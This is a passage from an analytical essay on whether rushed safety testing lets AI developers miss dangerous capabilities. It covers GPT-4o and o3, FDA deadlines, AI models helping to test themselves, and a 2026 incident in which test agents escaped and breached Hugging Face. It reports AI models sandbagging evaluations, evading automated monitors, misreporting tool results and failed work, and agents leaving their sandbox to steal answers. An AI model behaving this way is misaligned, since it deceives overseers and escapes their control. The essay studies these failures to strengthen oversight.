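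The developers' reply is therefore convincing for a model far below a threshold, but much less so for one close to it. Taking the highest score and having colleagues criticise the report are still useful, but neither measures how much ability the developer's best scaffold has missed. As models approach a threshold, developers need either more thorough testing or an argument that doesn't depend on the model lacking the ability.

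### What developers still claimed in late 2026

By late 2026 developers had often switched to arguments that did not depend on a model lacking an ability. OpenAI's ratings for its newest models include few claims of inability. Its framework has two main levels, High and Critical, and a rating below either level is a claim that the model lacks the abilities that define it. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

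| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical | High | High |

In cybersecurity, the inability claim is gone. In biology, OpenAI no longer claims that its models cannot give a novice meaningful help with a known threat. It still claims that they cannot help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, and that they cannot do all the engineering without human help. The claim that its best public model was below High for AI self-improvement lasted less than eleven weeks, from the launch of GPT-6 Astra to the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra.

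Anthropic has moved the same way in some areas. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards would be unnecessary if the model couldn't do the tasks. As of June, however, Anthropic still maintained that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

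A developer can stop claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability without proving that the model has it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a High rating in biology as a precaution, after it passed the warning level on three of four tests, and said that laboratory studies might change the conclusion. Errors in capability testing then matter less, because the company has already assumed the worse case. Safety instead depends on refusals, monitoring and other safeguards, which have their own problems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the company is less and less able to rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning.

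The surviving biology claim for GPT-6 Astra still depends heavily on the quality of the tests. It rests on four proxy tasks, three of them new. In one, the model predicts how well bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of various mammals. It scored 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. It came closest to a threshold on a task about viral shells, scoring 0.528 against 0.600. OpenAI describes all its evaluations as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also calls the thresholds preliminary and says it had difficulty setting those for the three new tasks, for which it consulted 14 outside experts. So no one knows whether 0.75 is the right threshold for the coronavirus task, even though the model scored well below it.

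OpenAI also retired two older tests. In one, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. The name of a setting in the test software included "single_true", and some interim checkpoints inferred from it that only one protein would bind. OpenAI found the fault by reading those checkpoints' transcripts, so testing across checkpoints helped here.

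Newer models may also be harder to test because they can tell when someone is testing them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on evaluations without its monitors noticing, though only when researchers instructed it to try. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Its scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging might be part of the reason. Mowshowitz thinks the GPT-6.2 models probably don't belong at the Critical level in biology, but is not confident of this.

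## Whether a shorter testing window hides capabilities (GPT-4o and o3)

Press reports on two OpenAI launches, GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, are detailed enough to check parts of the developers' reply. Both times, people involved in the evaluations complained that they had only days to do them. It is harder to establish whether the haste hid a dangerous capability, partly because most of the people who complained spoke anonymously.

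### GPT-4o's week of testing

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It then wrote its Preparedness Framework, a policy for rating how dangerous a model's capabilities are and deciding what each rating allows. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. In 2024 the Washington Post, citing three anonymous sources, reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through their tests to meet it. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The testers then compressed the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from staff. One of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process."

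According to the same report, the unhappy employees expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected to how OpenAI had treated its new policy, and none of them claimed to have seen a danger that the tests missed.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests and that preparation had started well before. In April, when it was clear that time would be short, the representative and senior leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs and scheduled human evaluators in different cities to start as soon as the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

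The representative still admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its whole approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for more safety work, and would allow more time in future.

This preparation would have helped with some subclaims more than others. A dry run can reveal a crashing practice server or confusing instructions for the human evaluators, but not which scaffold suits the final model, because the team doesn't have that model yet. The fallback probably also eased the release pressure on testers, because a bad result would have changed which version OpenAI launched without stopping the launch.

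But as part of the preparation, OpenAI also warned its internal reviewers, the Safety Advisory Group, that they would have limited time to analyse the results. So by OpenAI's own account, the launch date was a common cause of time pressure on both the testers and their reviewers.

### The disputed persuasion rating

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal published a second account. According to Beebom's summary, researchers had nine days for the safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. Reporters at Fortune then confirmed parts of the story with their own sources. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that safety teams pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI wanted to present GPT-4o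 on 13 May, the day before Google's developer conference. The company denies this and says that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

If the figures are right, each tester worked about 180 hours in those nine days, as many as in four and a half ordinary weeks. The shorter window may therefore have reduced their working time less than it seems. But they lost sleep and the chance to look at the results again, and both matter most for running and grading the tests.

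Kahn and colleagues report that OpenAI had not finished or verified all its testing when it launched GPT-4o, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. One of their sources said a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's opinions or get them to do something. The researcher told colleagues that the rating might be "high" rather than the "medium" OpenAI had announced. Under its policy at the time, OpenAI could not release a model rated high until safeguards had lowered the rating to medium.

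OpenAI replied that the later tests gave higher ratings because of a methodological flaw, and that hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely. The second claim is weak evidence on this point, because people who are talked into a false belief by a chatbot are unlikely to notice and report it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), published in August, nearly three months after the launch, calls the persuasion risk "borderline medium". That border is between low and medium, so the official rating and the researcher's view were almost a full level apart. OpenAI based the rating on an experiment in which participants read GPT-4o's articles on political topics or discussed such topics with it as a chatbot. It compared the effect on their opinions with that of articles by professional writers. Overall, GPT-4o was no more persuasive than the writers, but it beat them in three of twelve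 comparisons. OpenAI had registered its thresholds in advance, which made it harder to adjust them to the result. The card's discussion of persuasion doesn't mention the higher ratings or the flaw that produced them.

If the researcher was right, the hurried tests understated what GPT-4o could do, whereas OpenAI's account implies that those tests were sound and that the later ones, run without a launch deadline, were flawed. The public evidence doesn't show who was right. OpenAI's reply could be another case of evaluators checking alarming results harder than reassuring ones, but OpenAI would have replied the same way if the later tests really were flawed.

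The card contains one comparison between faster and slower work. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text output only, so it had longer to study the voice version. For voice, it improved its method for measuring how far opinions moved and surveyed participants again a week later, which would hardly fit into a nine-day window. More than 3,800 people took part. Audio clips made by the model had 78% of the effect of human ones, conversations with it had 65%, and little of the effect was left after a week. The extra time seems to have allowed a better experiment, but the model was still rated low, so the experiment uncovered no hidden ability here. Voice and text may also persuade people differently, which limits the comparison.

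The other ratings look safer. In cybersecurity, GPT-4o had ten attempts at each of 172 capture-the-flag exercises. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI attributes some of the failures to the model printing large files that filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. A scaffold that trimmed long files might have prevented this, so the elicitation was probably incomplete. But the model also missed key insights and stuck with strategies that weren't working, and a better scaffold may not have helped much with those problems.

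In the tests of autonomy, an automated grader passed a few failed attempts, which made GPT-4o look more capable than it was. In one, the model had started a web server but never did the work the server was meant to do. OpenAI's staff caught this by reading the records, although the card doesn't say whether they did so before the launch. METR tested the model after the text launch and found no significant increase in autonomous abilities over GPT-4.

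### o3 and the comparison with GPT-4

Eleven months after GPT-4o's release, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that testing windows had generally become shorter. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), says that the report had eight sources and that OpenAI was preparing to release o3 the following week. Staff and outside testers had recently had only days for their evaluations. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, they sometimes had less than a week, and one current tester used the word "reckless".

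The sources contrasted this with GPT-4, which had six months of testing. JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of an article about the Financial Times report, adds that testers found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. This is the most direct evidence from any of these launches that a short testing window can hide capabilities. A one-week test of GPT-4 would have missed them unless the testers had known where to look.

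The comparison probably exaggerates how much testing OpenAI has given up. When GPT-4 came out, Fortune (2023) described the six months as a period of fine-tuning the model for safety and ease of use. Outside experts did spend months looking for dangers, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). But they worked on early versions while OpenAI was still changing the model, and they were exploring a new kind of system with few existing tests. By 2025 OpenAI could rerun in hours many of the tests it had built since. It could not rerun the open-ended exploration, which is how people find capabilities they did not expect.

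In The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, says the company has found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI says automated tests have made testing more efficient.

One of two narrower complaints in the Financial Times report came from a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the company tested checkpoints instead of the model it released and called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. According to the system card for o3-mini, a smaller model that preceded o3, red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, and every other test used the launched model. Further training had made small improvements to the launched model, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results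 still held. As with Anthropic's human trials of Opus 4.6, it is sensible to save effort by not repeating these tests if the changes really were small.

Work on a model may not always be finished before its release. Kahn and colleagues report that an OpenAI team that normally finished before a launch was still refining o1, a model from September 2024, after the public had begun using a preview of it. Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, who served on the board's safety committee, responded that the release had involved rigorous evaluations at every step.

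The second complaint was about fine-tuning. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions of its models for misuse such as making biological weapons. This testing requires custom datasets, training and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the o3-mini card mentions GPT-4o solving one biological task after fine-tuning, but reports no such result for a newer model.

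OpenAI's published account of o3 is consistent with the complaint. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared developers' methods in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It found that OpenAI had tested a helpful-only version of o3 but had reported no fine-tuning for a particular field. Anthropic's entry was the same on both points, so a deadline at OpenAI can't be the whole explanation.

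In the system card for o3, OpenAI concluded that the model was below the High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Two months after the launch, Fortune (2025) quoted Heidecke as expecting some of o3's successors to reach the High level in biology. If its successors were about to cross the threshold, o3 may have been fairly close to it, so missing 10% or 20% of its ability could have mattered. Only a fine-tuned version of o3 could have shown how close it was.

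### Which kinds of elicitation take time

A short testing window limits some kinds of elicitation more than others. Repeated attempts need more computing but hardly any more staff, so a team with one week can still make them if it has enough computers. In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) describes running each cyber exercise 16 times and working out how often the model would succeed at least once in 12 attempts. A model that solves an exercise 5% of the time would solve it at least once in 12 independent attempts 46% of the time (1 − 0.95^12). OpenAI also used 12 attempts for o3's cyber exercises, and for multiple-choice questions on biological risks it took the most common of 32 answers.

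Fine-tuning needs experts to prepare the examples, and a new scaffold needs several rounds of trial and error. When METR had GPT-4.5 for seven days, it ran what it called quick experiments in a scaffold optimised for o1. One would expect evaluators in a hurry to reuse a scaffold in this way.

So a shorter window plausibly removes mainly fine-tuning and scaffold design, and the Financial Times's sources said the same about fine-tuning. OpenAI acknowledges that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could reveal abilities in GPT-4.5 that neither its staff nor its outside testers saw.

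The scaffold experiment in *AI4AI at Test-Time* doesn't show how much ability testers miss for each week they lose, because it didn't vary staff time. A more direct experiment would give several teams the same model for different lengths of time and compare their scores. OpenAI's published cyber results don't show this either. GPT-4.5 solved 53% of its high-school exercises and GPT-4o solved 19% of its own, but the models, the exercises and the number of attempts all differed.

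### Which subclaims suffered

Whether OpenAI cut testing short is a separate question from whether a subclaim turned out to be false, though the press reports treat them as one.

| Subclaim | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes to harm | No evidence of a gap | Suspected, because some of GPT-4's capabilities took two months to find |
| Proxy tasks | Suspected for persuasion only | No evidence of a gap |
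| Elicitation | Probably incomplete in cybersecurity, with low scores | No reported fine-tuning for particular fields; effect unknown |
| Running and grading | Unfinished and unverified at launch, according to anonymous sources; error disputed | Suspected, because testers described less thorough work |
| Tested model represents released one | No evidence of a gap; OpenAI reports a final round of tests before launch | Use of checkpoints reported; OpenAI says they were nearly identical |

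No one has publicly proved any of the five subclaims false for either model. The evidence of damage is strongest for how GPT-4o's tests were run and checked, since OpenAI itself confirmed the single week, the squeezed timing and the limited time for reviewers. The gap in o3's elicitation is fairly well documented, but its cause is not. OpenAI might have skipped fine-tuning for lack of time, to save money, or because it thought the model was too weak for fine-tuning to matter.

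Neither case shows one deadline weakening all five subclaims. GPT-4o comes closest, because its deadline put pressure on two or three of them and on the review at the same time. OpenAI's preparations probably partly protected the other subclaims.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous sources. They had good reasons not to be named, including fear of retaliation and the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI's staff had signed. But the three people who spoke to the Post may be among those who later spoke to the Journal and to Fortune, so the number of independent witnesses is unknown. The sources may also be unrepresentative, because satisfied employees seldom contact reporters. The named critics mostly spoke about the company in general. William Saunders, a former research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work aimed at meeting shipping dates, but he had resigned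 in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told the Financial Times that AI companies were "all in a rush".

The anonymous accounts are most credible where OpenAI agrees with them, as it does on the length of GPT-4o's evaluation. They are least credible on the persuasion result, because the report of a "high" rating seems to come from one person describing a colleague's finding.

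### A rule that depends on competitors

Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. In it, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI would now consider releasing a model rated high risk if it had taken suitable precautions, and even one rated critical risk if a rival had already released a similar model. Under the old policy, OpenAI could not release any model rated above medium risk.

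Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the update overall but criticised it for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI dropped that requirement within days of reports that the company wasn't meeting it. It also stopped testing models for persuasion before release, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. A researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, found this reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a launch.

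In the clause about competitors, OpenAI confirms that a rival's behaviour can affect its own safety requirements. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, saw the clause as a sign that a race to the bottom was speeding up. His concern has some merit, because if several developers adopted such a clause, one careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safety requirements.

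But the clause concerns the safeguards a model needs, while an inability argument concerns the rating, which comes first. The clause doesn't permit shorter tests or more generous grading. The new framework may even have led OpenAI to rate its models more honestly. While a high rating blocked a release, everyone working towards the launch had a reason to hope for a medium one. Once OpenAI could release a high-rated model with safeguards, a high rating was less of an obstacle, and OpenAI has since given one to several models.

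### Deadlines in drug reviews

Drug regulation has better data on the effects of deadlines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell, and fees from those companies pay for about half of its reviews of new drugs. In return, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs. Congress considers the agency's record of meeting these deadlines when it renews the power to collect the fees. The reviewers therefore face a deadline with money at stake, much like an evaluation team before a launch.

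Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied the effect in a 2008 New England Journal of Medicine paper on 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. The FDA had approved 97 of them within two months of the deadline. KFF Health News, in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, reports that 14% of these 97 later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, years after approval.

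The FDA objected that its records of approval times differed from the study's. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, also rejected the idea that deadlines affect safety, saying they were only guidelines and that the agency "won't approve a drug if we're not ready".

Carpenter published corrected figures that July. *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, also from KFF Health News, reports that he admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but said the FDA had missed many as well.

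| | Approved near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures (March 2008) | 14% of 97 | 3% of 216 |
| Revised figures (July 2008) | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The correction reduced the relative risk from more than four times to about three times, but it hardly changed the gap in percentage points. Few drugs were affected, about 13 near the deadline and 11 among the rest. If three of those 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 12% near the deadline and 6% among the rest, a much smaller gap but in the same direction.

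A larger problem is that the timing of approvals was not random. Reviewers may approve a straightforward drug early and argue over a difficult one until the last few weeks. Difficult drugs would then cluster near the deadline and cause more problems later, even if the deadline didn't affect anyone's judgement. Carpenter accepted that the study could not show that two more months would have made the difference for any particular drug.

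The study is therefore evidence that deadlines lead expert reviewers to miss dangers, even in an organisation whose main job is to find them. Its threefold difference shouldn't be applied to AI, because even a hurried FDA review takes months and draws on clinical trials in patients. To repeat the study with AI models, researchers would need to know how long each evaluation took and which ratings later proved wrong. They could not yet classify GPT-4o's persuasion rating, because OpenAI and its critics still disagree about whether it was wrong.

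## Whether automated testing relieves the pressure or adds another shared cause

A developer that won't move its launch date can still fit in more testing by automating it. Much of an evaluator's work is writing and running code, which AI models now do quickly. One person would need more than six weeks to read the 5,000 records from the cyber evaluation described earlier, while a model could probably read them in an afternoon. A model could also repair practice servers, write new exercises and try out scaffolds.

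But the same model may then do part of the work behind every subclaim. If its training data mostly describes older and weaker AI models, it may underestimate the new model at every step, like the earlier team with the outdated belief. Separate biology and cyber teams that might otherwise make different errors may also make the same ones if they share an assistant, a code library and a grader.

Automated testing can make rushed evaluations more reliable and still add a common cause of error. In the earlier worked example, each subclaim had an 80% chance of being true in a rushed evaluation and a 98% chance in an unrushed one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automation raises these to 95% and 99% but adds a 5% chance that a fault in the shared tools makes the argument fail.

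| Chance that the argument holds | By hand | Automated, no shared fault | Automated, 5% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed evaluation | 33% | 77% | 74% |
| Unrushed evaluation | 90% | 95% | 90% |

On these numbers, a rushed team should clearly automate, because the chance of a shared fault would have to reach about 58% to cancel the gain. A team with enough time gains nothing, because the 5% risk of a shared fault cancels the improvement. But a rushed team also has the least time to check its tools, so its risk of a shared fault is probably higher. If its reviewers use the same tools, they are less likely to notice a fault.

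In the scaffold experiment described earlier, an AI model wrote the scaffolds that raised the smaller model's accuracy, which is some evidence that automation can help. Scaffold design is among the tasks evaluators tend to cut when testing time is short, so automation may be most useful for the work that deadlines harm most.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 helped to test itself

Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.6 system card that its staff used the model extensively, through the coding tool Claude Code, to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company warns that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software that measures its abilities. It also warns that, as models improve and schedules stay compressed, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

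Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have tampered with the test software. It believed its standard training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. But that lack of evidence comes partly from tests of the same model. If Opus 4.6 had tampered with the software, those tests might also have failed to reveal its goals.

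The reasoning is only partly circular, because the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs ran their own tests, and Anthropic also had reports from people who had used the model in a pilot. Anthropic doesn't specify in its discussion which tests Opus 4.6 helped debug, so it is hard to know how much of the in-house evidence was independent of the model.

Anthropic had also found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. In a separate report on sabotage, published shortly after the launch, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". It did not believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence.

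Anthropic's confidence in its standard training now looks less justified. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an error that Anthropic disclosed in the training of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026. In 7.8% of training episodes, the error exposed the model's written reasoning to the process that rewarded the model. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful to evaluators who read it for signs of sandbagging. Nothing suggests that the error gave any of these models dangerous goals, but the same error affected all four, including the one that Anthropic had defended by appealing to its standard practices.

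A model can also spoil a test without any bad goals. Suppose a practice server keeps crashing, and an evaluator asks the model to get the evaluation to finish. The model changes the script to record each crash as a failed attempt. The evaluation finishes and the log looks clean, but the score is too low. An evaluator with time to read the change would object to it, but one working close to a release might not read it.

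Anthropic has seen models make similar errors. The Opus 4.6 card includes a case study on misrepresenting tool results, and Mowshowitz lists an incident in which Mythos Preview made up an elaborate report after a tool returned nothing. The May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports a test of how honestly models summarise coding work, in which Mythos Preview failed to flag failures 27.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 3.7% of the time. Even at 3.7%, a team that relies on thousands of summaries would miss some failures. These ordinary errors seem more likely than deliberate sabotage to damage an automated evaluation, and Anthropic's reasons for calling the risk small don't address them.

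### Mythos Preview's comment on Claude Opus 4.7

The system card for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, also mentions time pressure, but here the remark came from a model. According to *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), which quotes the passage, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of its alignment assessment and access to relevant staff discussions on Slack, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important.

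Mythos Preview wrote that the draft was a fair summary but milder in places than the detailed findings. It also wrote that staff had assembled the assessment "under real time pressure", would have liked more time to resolve some open questions, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. The website allthings.how reports that Anthropic broadly agreed. Anthropic's agreement is better evidence of the time pressure than Mythos Preview's comment, because Anthropic knew how its staff had worked.

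The comment is about alignment, meaning what the model tends to do, rather than the tests of dangerous capabilities. But evaluators use evidence about alignment to rule out sandbagging, so a hurried alignment assessment also weakens the subclaim about elicitation. One open question concerns an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Its deceptive behaviour increased slightly more than that of earlier models. Anthropic called the effect modest, but found it moderately concerning that some of the model's honesty might depend on its situation resembling an evaluation.

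Mythos Preview's review was also narrow. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic asked whether the draft matched what its staff had concluded, not whether they were right. If the staff shared a mistaken belief, an accurate draft would repeat it and pass the review. Mowshowitz quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who defends the method by arguing that outsiders can more easily trust a company not to lie about a model's answer than trust its staff to judge a messy question as a neutral person would. This is a reasonable argument for using a model to catch misreporting, but such a review doesn't help with errors the staff have missed.

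Anthropic repeated the review for Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview found the draft mostly accurate and suggested three improvements. One was to confirm that a claim about late training applied to the released version, which is a useful check on the last of the five subclaims.

Anthropic relied heavily on Opus 4.7 to assess its successor, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 summarised training transcripts so that staff could look for worrying behaviour, and it scored Opus 4.8 against the principles that Anthropic wants its models to follow. A helpful-only version of Opus 4.7 was one of two models that conducted the automated audits. Anthropic acknowledged that the scores might inherit Opus 4.7's biases, and tested whether model judges scored work more generously when it was labelled as Claude's. That test would detect favouritism, but not a mistake that Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 both make because Anthropic trained them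 in similar ways.

Anthropic said in the Opus 4.6 card that it was developing mitigations, and some later steps help. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes a 24-hour alignment check on an early version before staff began using it internally. Such a check can keep an untested model away from the test software, but this one missed the model's most concerning behaviours, and one day is itself very little time for testing.

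In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no sandbagging and no long-term evasion of oversight. It also found the model less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more willing to say things it knew were false when a system prompt told it to. That would be a serious weakness in a reviewer. Monitoring for bad behaviour is unlikely to catch the evaluator's altered script, since the model was only doing what the evaluator had asked.

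### OpenAI's cyber test and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents working on a capability test at OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a routine measurement of the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. The internal model was responsible for most of the breach. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, which was good elicitation but made the test more dangerous.

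OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the breach.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed agents communicating in unintended ways and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to the cyber test; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had seriously compromised an internal service, and took it offline |
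| 7 July | Cyber tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informed Hugging Face |

The breach therefore began two weeks after the June alert, and OpenAI took another eight days to notice that something was wrong. The immediate damage was limited. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

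OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. When the tests resumed, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but they did not cover these tests. One of its lessons is that security controls must be independent of one another, as nuclear engineers advise for backups.

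OpenAI's report doesn't establish why staff let the tests continue. It focuses on technical lessons, and OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

Some employees blame the release schedule. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of a New York Times report about two workers who emailed top executives months before the breach because they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The workers, who spoke anonymously, said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

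The Times had seen messages in which the employees gave the warning, so this account is stronger than one based on memory alone. If it is right, executives put a release date ahead of a specific warning about how OpenAI ran its evaluations. But the account doesn't show that the schedule caused the breach. The research model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no launch date depended directly on its score. On-call staff may have let the June run continue because strange network activity seemed normal for a hacking test. The monitoring the two workers wanted also might not have caught these agents in time.

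Other critics blame company culture and competition, problems a company could have even with no launch planned that month. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, NYU professor Justin Cappos argues that competition leaves companies little incentive to adopt safety controls on their own.

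Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI also merged safety and research under a new vice president that July, as Johannes Heidecke left. News of the merger came after the signs in May and June, so it probably doesn't explain why staff missed them. But the merger puts more of the people who build models and the people who test them under one manager.

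The breach shows how automated tests can mislead, though it doesn't prove any of OpenAI's capability scores wrong. The agents were looking for solutions and other material that would help with their exercises. A grader that checks only the final answer would accept a stolen one. The theft was itself strong evidence of hacking ability, but OpenAI learned of it from its security investigation, not from the test score.

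OpenAI's plan covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. OpenAI will monitor the agents' written reasoning more widely and handle incidents through a central process. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also discusses the coverage of safeguards in internal evaluations and the risk of giving models difficult tasks with no safe way to give up. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which its *Safety* news page describes as a new way to track and stop AI workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

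These measures should make a dangerous test easier to notice and stop. But on 27 June staff had already noticed the activity and apparently could have stopped the run, so a better way to stop it would have helped only if someone had been willing to use it.

### How to keep automated checks independent

People can catch many shared faults by reading a small random sample of the records, because a shared fault tends to appear often. If a server setting spoils 20% of runs, someone who reads 20 random records has a 99% chance of seeing at least one spoiled run (1 − 0.8^20). At three minutes per record, this takes an hour. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of runs, the reader would need about 300 records, or 15 hours.

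The reader of the records also has to recognise the fault. If the scaffold lacks a debugger, every record shows the model working without one, and none of them looks faulty.

Using a different model as the grader helps catch mistakes that people don't have time to look for. Suppose a grader misses 10% of faulty runs. Adding a second grader that also misses 10%, but whose errors are unrelated, would reduce this to 1%. If the second grader came from the same family and missed 60% of the faults that the first one missed, the pair would still miss 6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why agreement between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is weaker evidence than agreement between models from different developers. Even models from different developers may miss some of the same faults, since they are trained on much of the same text.

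A second team can also write its own scaffold and grading script without looking at the first team's. If the two versions give different scores, at least one probably has a fault. This takes more staff time than the other checks, so it makes most sense for tests where the model is close to a danger threshold. If both teams ask the same AI assistant to write the code, both versions may have the same bug.

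These checks don't measure how many faults a developer is still missing, but evaluators can estimate that number by planting known errors. If they plant 20 and the automated review finds 15, it catches about 75% of errors like those. If it also finds 30 real errors, there were probably about 40, so around 10 remain.

According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested a similar test for Mythos Preview's review of Opus 4.7, in which someone would make Anthropic's summary unreasonable to various degrees and see what happened. Without such a test, the verdict that the summary was fair is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether Mythos Preview would have objected to an unfair one.

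Evaluators can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of, so the estimate of 10 remaining errors doesn't include any other kinds. A model that recognises a planted error as a test may also review the work more carefully than it normally would. Evaluators can prepare planted errors and second scripts long before the final model arrives, but they can't read its records until afterwards, when they have the least time.

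## Whether one cause can spoil a whole safety case (the RAF Nimrod)

The safety case for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), turned out to be wrong. Fourteen people died, and an independent inquiry spent nearly two years finding out why. The Nimrod can therefore show how errors spread through a faulty safety argument, which the launches of GPT-4o and o3 cannot do because nobody has publicly proved that their tests missed a dangerous capability.

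### The fire

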